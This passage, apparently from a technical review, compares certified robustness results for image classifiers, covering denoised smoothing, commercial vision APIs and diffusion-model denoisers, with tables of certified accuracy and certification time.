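There seems to be no dedicated replication of the paper, but Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, re-ran the white-box method on CIFAR-10 as a baseline for their own. With the best training setup from the original paper, they got a clean accuracy of 71.8% and certified 51.7% of images at radius 0.25. The original figures are 72% and 56%. Their Gaussian-trained classifier certified 60.6%, close to the original 59%. (They give the noise variance as 0.25, which would mean σ = 0.5, but the clean accuracies match the original results at σ = 0.25.)

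The denoiser therefore still helps in the re-run, but the method trails Gaussian training by 9 points instead of 3. Zhang and colleagues used one denoiser architecture, while the original figure is the best of three, which may explain the difference. When they trained an autoencoder along with the denoiser and placed it between the denoiser and the classifier, certified accuracy rose to 59.1%. This is further evidence that the original denoisers, not the frozen classifier, limited the method.

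### Four commercial services

Salman and colleagues also tested the method on image-recognition services from Azure, Google, AWS and Clarifai, whose models are not public. Each service returns labels with confidence scores, and Salman and colleagues used the top label as the prediction. They took 100 random ImageNet images, made 100 copies of each with noise added at σ = 0.25, denoised the copies, and sent them to each service. They trained the denoisers with MSE loss, with or without fine-tuning on ResNet surrogates.

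Smoothing the services with either kind of denoiser certified more images than smoothing them directly, and the fine-tuned denoisers generally did best. This is a harder test of transfer than the ResNet experiments, since nobody outside the companies knew what the target models were. With 100 images, the standard error can be as large as five percentage points, so small differences between denoisers mean little. Using the top label also makes the task harder than it needs to be. If noise swaps "elephant" and "animal" at the top of the list, the vote splits even though both labels are right.

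The number of queries severely limits the radius. If all 100 copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is 0.933, at the usual 0.1% error rate, and the radius is about 0.37. If 90 agree, it drops to 0.19, and with fewer than 66 the procedure abstains. The limits for σ = 0.25 are:

| Queries per image | Lower bound on p_A if all agree | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.37 |
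| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |

Certifying an image at radius 0.5, the radius of the headline ImageNet results, takes at least 301 queries, even if every answer agrees, so the 100-query test could not certify any image at that radius. Salman and colleagues chose 100 queries for budget reasons and confirmed on Azure that 1,000 queries give higher certified accuracy.

A customer who pays per image pays 100 times as much for a certified answer as for an ordinary one, and ten times as much again to raise the maximum radius from 0.37 to 0.62. On a 224 × 224 image, a radius of 0.37 covers a change of about a quarter of an intensity level per pixel, if every pixel changes equally. A customer could reserve certification for the few images where an error would be expensive, but it makes little sense for routine traffic at these prices.

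Zhang and colleagues object that choosing a surrogate requires knowing what kind of model the target is and what it does, which may be difficult for a specialized medical system, for example. They train the denoiser using only the target's outputs, estimating gradients by changing the input slightly and observing how the output changes. Doing this directly on CIFAR-10 certified only 19% of images at radius 0.25, because each image has 3,072 values to vary. Using an autoencoder to compress each image to 192 numbers and varying those one at a time raised this to 55%, compared with the 45% that Salman and colleagues achieved with surrogates.

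The method is practical only for a model that the defender can query almost for free. At 192 queries per image, one pass through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes nearly 10 million queries, and training ran for 600 passes. The method also works poorly on larger images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, its certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 53%, compared with 82% for a white-box denoiser.

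## Diffusion models as denoisers: higher certified accuracy and what it costs

Weak denoisers limited denoised smoothing in 2020. Diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, are much stronger denoisers because they learn to remove Gaussian noise at many levels. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) put a public diffusion model in front of a public classifier without training either. They certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, compared with 33% for the 2020 denoisers.

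### Matching the noise

Randomized smoothing adds noise to an image and leaves the image at full strength. A diffusion model expects the image to fade as the noise grows. At each timestep of its schedule, its training inputs have the form

√α · x + √(1 − α) · ε, where ε ~ N(0, I),

and α falls from near 1 towards 0 as the timestep increases. Multiplying a smoothed copy x + σε by √α gives √α · x + √α · σε. This has the right form when √α · σ = √(1 − α), or

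σ² = (1 − α)/α.

The defender solves this for α, finds the matching timestep, scales the noisy copy by √α, runs the diffusion model once and classifies the result.

Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the usual 0 to 1, so σ must be doubled first. Noise of σ = 0.5 becomes 1.0 on the model's scale, which gives (1 − α)/α = 1 and α = 0.5. The model receives the noisy copy multiplied by about 0.71. The same model also covers σ = 0.25, where α is 0.8, and σ = 1.0, where α is 0.2.

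### Why one step beats the full process

A diffusion model usually generates an image in hundreds of steps. At each step it estimates the finished image, then mixes that estimate with the current noisy image and some fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues keep the first estimate and stop. This saves hundreds of passes through the model and makes the classifier more accurate. The first estimate can already use all the information about the original in the noisy copy, and adding fresh noise at each step destroys some of that information.

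At σ = 1.0, the single-step images are blurry but mostly faithful. The full process gives sharper images, but it adds some false detail, which can turn the object into something else. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved in *DiffSmooth* that the single-step image approximates the average of the images the full process could produce from the same noisy copy, which explains the blur.

The fresh noise, rather than the number of steps, seems to lower accuracy. Carlini and colleagues also tried a deterministic sampler, which adds no fresh noise and needs 35 passes through the diffusion model. With a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy on denoised images rose from 64.0% to 73.0% at σ = 0.5, and from 35.8% to 53.8% at σ = 1.0. A stronger classifier gained only 1.5 and 3.2 points. They didn't certify any images this way, and running 35 passes for each of thousands of noisy copies would take a lot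 of computation.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues combined a diffusion model of 552 million parameters with BEiT, a classifier of 305 million. They certified 1,000 images with 10,000 noisy copies each. The best certified accuracies, in percent, are:

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoised smoothing (2020) | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
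| Gaussian training | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| SmoothAdv | 56 | 45 | 38 | 28 | 20 |
| Diffusion denoised smoothing | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The lead over SmoothAdv is 15 points at radius 0.5 but disappears by radius 1.5, and SmoothAdv is 7 points ahead at 3.0. The number of samples explains some of SmoothAdv's advantage at 3.0. With 10,000 copies and σ = 1.0, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.2, and certifying 3.0 requires at least 9,997 copies to receive the same label. With the 100,000 copies used for SmoothAdv, about 99.9% is enough. However, when Zhang and colleagues re-certified public SmoothAdv models with 10,000 copies, they still got 18.8% at radius 3.0, so the number of samples does not explain most of the gap.

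Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise the diffusion model generates an object of the wrong class. Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, describe how this harms the vote. If the noise has hidden the object completely, a good denoiser should produce a variety of objects, so that the vote splits and the procedure abstains. But diffusion models sometimes keep producing objects of one class that fits the background, and the smoothed classifier then predicts the wrong class with high confidence.

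### How much of the gain comes from the denoiser

Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on CIFAR-10 that differed only in the noise levels they saw. They then measured a classifier's accuracy on denoised images, in percent:

| Noise in training | Tested at σ = 0.25 | Tested at σ = 0.5 | Tested at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested level only | 79.0 | 60.1 | 35.5 |
| All three tested levels | 81.6 | 68.1 | 43.0 |
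| Every level from 0 to 1.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 46.0 |
| The full diffusion range | 85.5 | 72.3 | 44.8 |

A denoiser trained on many noise levels outperforms one trained only on the level being tested, by 12 points at σ = 0.5. The 2020 denoisers were each trained on a single level, which is probably one reason they did worse.

The classifiers in the ImageNet comparison also differ. BEiT is about twelve times the size of the ResNet-50 used for the SmoothAdv results, and its developers pre-trained it on a larger set of images. Zhang and colleagues report results for both classifiers with and without a diffusion denoiser, so readers can separate the effect of the classifier from that of the denoiser. The row for BEiT with a denoiser repeats the result published by Carlini and colleagues.

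| Classifier | Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Gaussian training, no denoiser | 48.6 | 37.0 | 25.4 | 18.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Unchanged, with diffusion denoiser | 49.0 | 33.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 |
| BEiT | Gaussian training, no denoiser | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 |
| BEiT | Unchanged, with diffusion denoiser | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |

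With an unchanged ResNet-50, the diffusion model raises certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 33% in 2020 to 49%, which matches Gaussian training. Replacing ResNet-50 with BEiT adds about 22 percentage points, with or without a denoiser. Most of the lead over SmoothAdv therefore comes from the larger classifier and its extra data. The diffusion model removes the need to retrain that classifier.

The CIFAR-10 results support the same conclusion. Carlini and colleagues used a 50-million-parameter diffusion model with two classifiers, a Wide-ResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer (ViT) pre-trained on a large ImageNet collection. They also fine-tuned each classifier on denoised training images.

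| Classifier | Extra data | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet, unchanged | No | 70.6 | 55.7 | 40.0 | 26.1 |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | No | 76.7 | 63.8 | 49.5 | 36.4 |
| ViT, unchanged | Yes | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| ViT, fine-tuned | Yes | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |

Without extra data or fine-tuning, the method reaches 55.7% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, slightly less than SmoothAdv's 58%. Fine-tuning adds 8 points, about as much as the larger pre-trained classifier.

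The paper's claim to beat all earlier methods doesn't hold at radius 0.25. Its comparison table lists SmoothAdv with extra data at 74.9%, but Salman and colleagues reported 81%, which is higher than any figure above. The table leaves out σ = 0.12, the noise level best suited to small radii.

### Training the classifier for denoised images

Fine-tuning helps because denoised images differ from the clean ones the classifier learned from. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace the difference to errors in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise. If the true noise is ε and the estimate is ε̂, the denoised image is

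x + σ(ε − ε̂),

with σ on the model's scale. An error of a given size in the estimate moves the image twice as far when σ doubles. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised versions grew steadily with σ.

An obvious remedy is to put the denoiser in front of a classifier that already copes with noise, such as one trained with SmoothAdv. Zhang and colleagues found that on ImageNet this is worse than using no denoiser at all. These are certified accuracies for ResNet-50, in percent:

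| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv alone | 52.6 | 42.2 | 34.6 | 25.2 | 18.8 |
| Diffusion denoiser and noise-trained classifier | 40.6 | 29.6 | 23.8 | 18.6 | 13.4 |
| DiffSmooth | 59.2 | 48.2 | 39.6 | 31.0 | 22.4 |

Denoised images don't match the training data of a classifier trained on noisy images, so DiffSmooth adds some noise back. It makes 21 noisy versions of each denoised image, averages the classifier's confidence over them and counts the top class as one vote. The certificate still holds because the proof also covers randomized base classifiers. Without the denoiser, the extra noise only hurts, and in one ImageNet test it cut certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 45.2% to 23.8%.

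Hedayatnia and colleagues instead train the classifier on the denoiser's worst errors. For each training image they draw a noise vector, change it in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss after denoising, and train on the denoised result. This resembles SmoothAdv, except that the attack alters the noise and not the image. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was 46.6%, compared with 42.8% for fine-tuning on random noise and 23.0% for an unchanged classifier. (Their average certified radii aren't comparable with other papers'. The published values match an average over correctly classified images only, which makes them larger.)

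Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, replace denoising followed by classification with a single pass through one network. They first train the network to give similar internal representations to the same image at neighbouring noise levels, and different representations to different images. They then fine-tune it to classify noisy images at each σ.

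Lei and colleagues report an average gain of 5.3 percentage points over diffusion-based methods, which they re-ran with a smaller classifier than BEiT. In their re-run, diffusion denoised smoothing certifies 61.0% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, ten points below the published figure.

The next table compares the published ImageNet results. Parameter counts include the denoiser.

| Method | Parameters (millions) | Noisy copies | Test images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 2.5 | Radius 3.0 |
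|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion denoised smoothing | 857 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | – | 13.1 |
| DiffSmooth with BEiT | 857 | 10,000 | 500 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 31.4 | 24.8 |
| Contrastive model | 177 | 100,000 | 500 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | 25.0 | – |
| Training on denoiser errors | 639 | 10,000 | 100 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 38 | 29 |

DiffSmooth has the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.5, and training on denoiser errors has the highest from 1.0 up. But with only 100 test images, most figures in the last row have a standard error of four to five points, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain. The results in the last row are still impressive, because its classifier has 87 million parameters, compared with 305 million for BEiT.

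### Choosing the noise level for each image

Since one diffusion model handles every σ, a system could use little noise on some images and more on others. But Súkeník and colleagues showed that for the certificate to hold, σ can hardly change between an image and its neighbours.

Jeong and Shin try the largest σ first and accept the predicted class if the vote is confident enough. Otherwise they move to the next smaller σ. The certified radius must then be small enough that no attack within it can make the vote at a larger σ confidently favor a different class.

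*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. (A 2024 method with the same name is unrelated.) The choice of σ is certified in the same way as the class, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. For example, if the choice is certified to radius 0.8 and the class to 1.2, the final radius is 0.8. Every image within that distance gets the same σ, so the limit found by Súkeník and colleagues doesn't apply. Each certificate gets half of the 0.1% error allowance.

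Their headline gains on ImageNet are 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These are relative improvements over the method of Jeong and Shin, and amount to between 3 and 7 percentage points. A fixed σ does better at every radius in their ImageNet table:

| Noise level | Clean (radius 0) | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
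| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Jeong and Shin's method | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

The results in the two fixed rows even come from an unchanged classifier, while Dual Randomized Smoothing fine-tunes its own. Dual Randomized Smoothing has the advantage that a single system has high clean accuracy and can still certify some images at radius 2.0. Jeong and Shin's method does this too, with higher certified accuracy at 2.0 and lower certified accuracy at the smaller radii.

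### Tasks other than classification

Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, measured what denoising does to other uses of an image model. They added noise to images, denoised them in one step and passed them to DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. They tested two noise levels, which under the diffusion model's usual schedule correspond to σ of roughly 0.02 and 1.0. For the smallest DINOv2 model, the results on unattacked images were:

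| Task | No denoising | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (accuracy, %) | 94.9 | 95.5 | 80.6 |
| Segmentation (overlap with the true regions, %) | 79.3 | 79.0 | 61.3 |
| Image retrieval (mean average precision, %) | 84.5 | 83.8 | 62.0 |
| Depth estimation (error, lower is better) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Segmentation and retrieval lose more performance than classification, and for the largest model the depth error rises by 57%. A blurry image may still show that there is a boat after the boat's outline has gone. High noise protected against every attack tested, with changes of up to three intensity levels per pixel. With low noise, the strongest attack reduced classification accuracy to 2.2%, even though it wasn't designed to account for the denoiser.

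Belousov and colleagues did not compute certificates. They also did not test noise levels near σ = 0.25 or 0.5, where diffusion denoised smoothing has its best results, so the loss on these tasks at those levels is unknown.

### The time to certify one image

Every noisy copy has to pass through the diffusion model. Lei and colleagues timed several methods on ImageNet with one graphics card. The last column is the total time divided by the number of copies.

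| Method | Noisy copies | Time per image | Time per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training or SmoothAdv, ResNet-50 | 100,000 | 80 s | 0.8 ms |
| Diffusion denoised smoothing | 10,000 | 232 s | 23 ms |
| DiffSmooth, 5 versions of each copy | 10,000 | 281 s | 28 ms |
| Contrastive model, 90 million parameters | 10,000 | 6 s | 0.6 ms |
| Contrastive model, 177 million parameters | 100,000 | 101 s | 1.0 ms |

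With a diffusion denoiser, each copy takes about 29 times as much computation as with ResNet-50 alone. The contrastive model avoids this extra computation. Lei and colleagues report an 85-fold reduction, which matches an average over three rival methods, one of which runs many denoising steps per copy and takes 17 minutes per image. Compared with diffusion denoised smoothing alone, the reduction is about 39-fold. This figure applies to the 90-million-parameter model, which has a certified accuracy of 62.6% at radius 0.5 and 45.2% at 1.0, lower than the larger model in the accuracy table.

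The timings in Carlini and colleagues are harder to use. On CIFAR-10 they processed 825 noisy copies per second, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes, and certifying the full test set at one noise level takes two weeks on one card. For ImageNet they report 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32, which taken literally means over four hours per certificate. If the 1.5 seconds are for a whole batch, a certificate takes about eight minutes, close to the 564 seconds that Zhang and colleagues measured on a different card.

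Of those 564 seconds, the denoiser took 553 and the classifier 11. Denoising fewer copies and classifying each one several times therefore saves time. With 2,000 denoised copies and five noisy versions of each, DiffSmooth with BEiT reached a certified accuracy of 75.6% at radius 0.5 and 60.0% at 1.0. Both figures are higher than those of diffusion denoised smoothing, which denoised five times as many copies. Scaling down the times measured for ResNet-50 gives about two minutes per image. The disadvantage is that the largest radius it can certify is smaller, about 2.7σ with 2,000 copies.

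Choosing σ for each image adds less time. On CIFAR-10 with 10,000 noisy copies per image, Dual Randomized Smoothing takes 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 seconds for a fixed σ.

Another option is to sample less. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation that treats the network as linear near the image. It reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and nearly ten times faster certification. Real networks are only approximately linear, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how the method accounts for the approximation error.

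Certified defenses that don't use random sampling avoid the thousands of passes per image that smoothing requires. *LipNeXt* (2026), which presents one such defense, calls that much computation prohibitive. It also argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is too high for security-critical uses, and that lowering it would take far more samples. The objection to the computation is fair, particularly when each pass includes a diffusion model. The argument about error rates is weaker, because by the earlier formula for the sampling limit, reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed for the same maximum radius.
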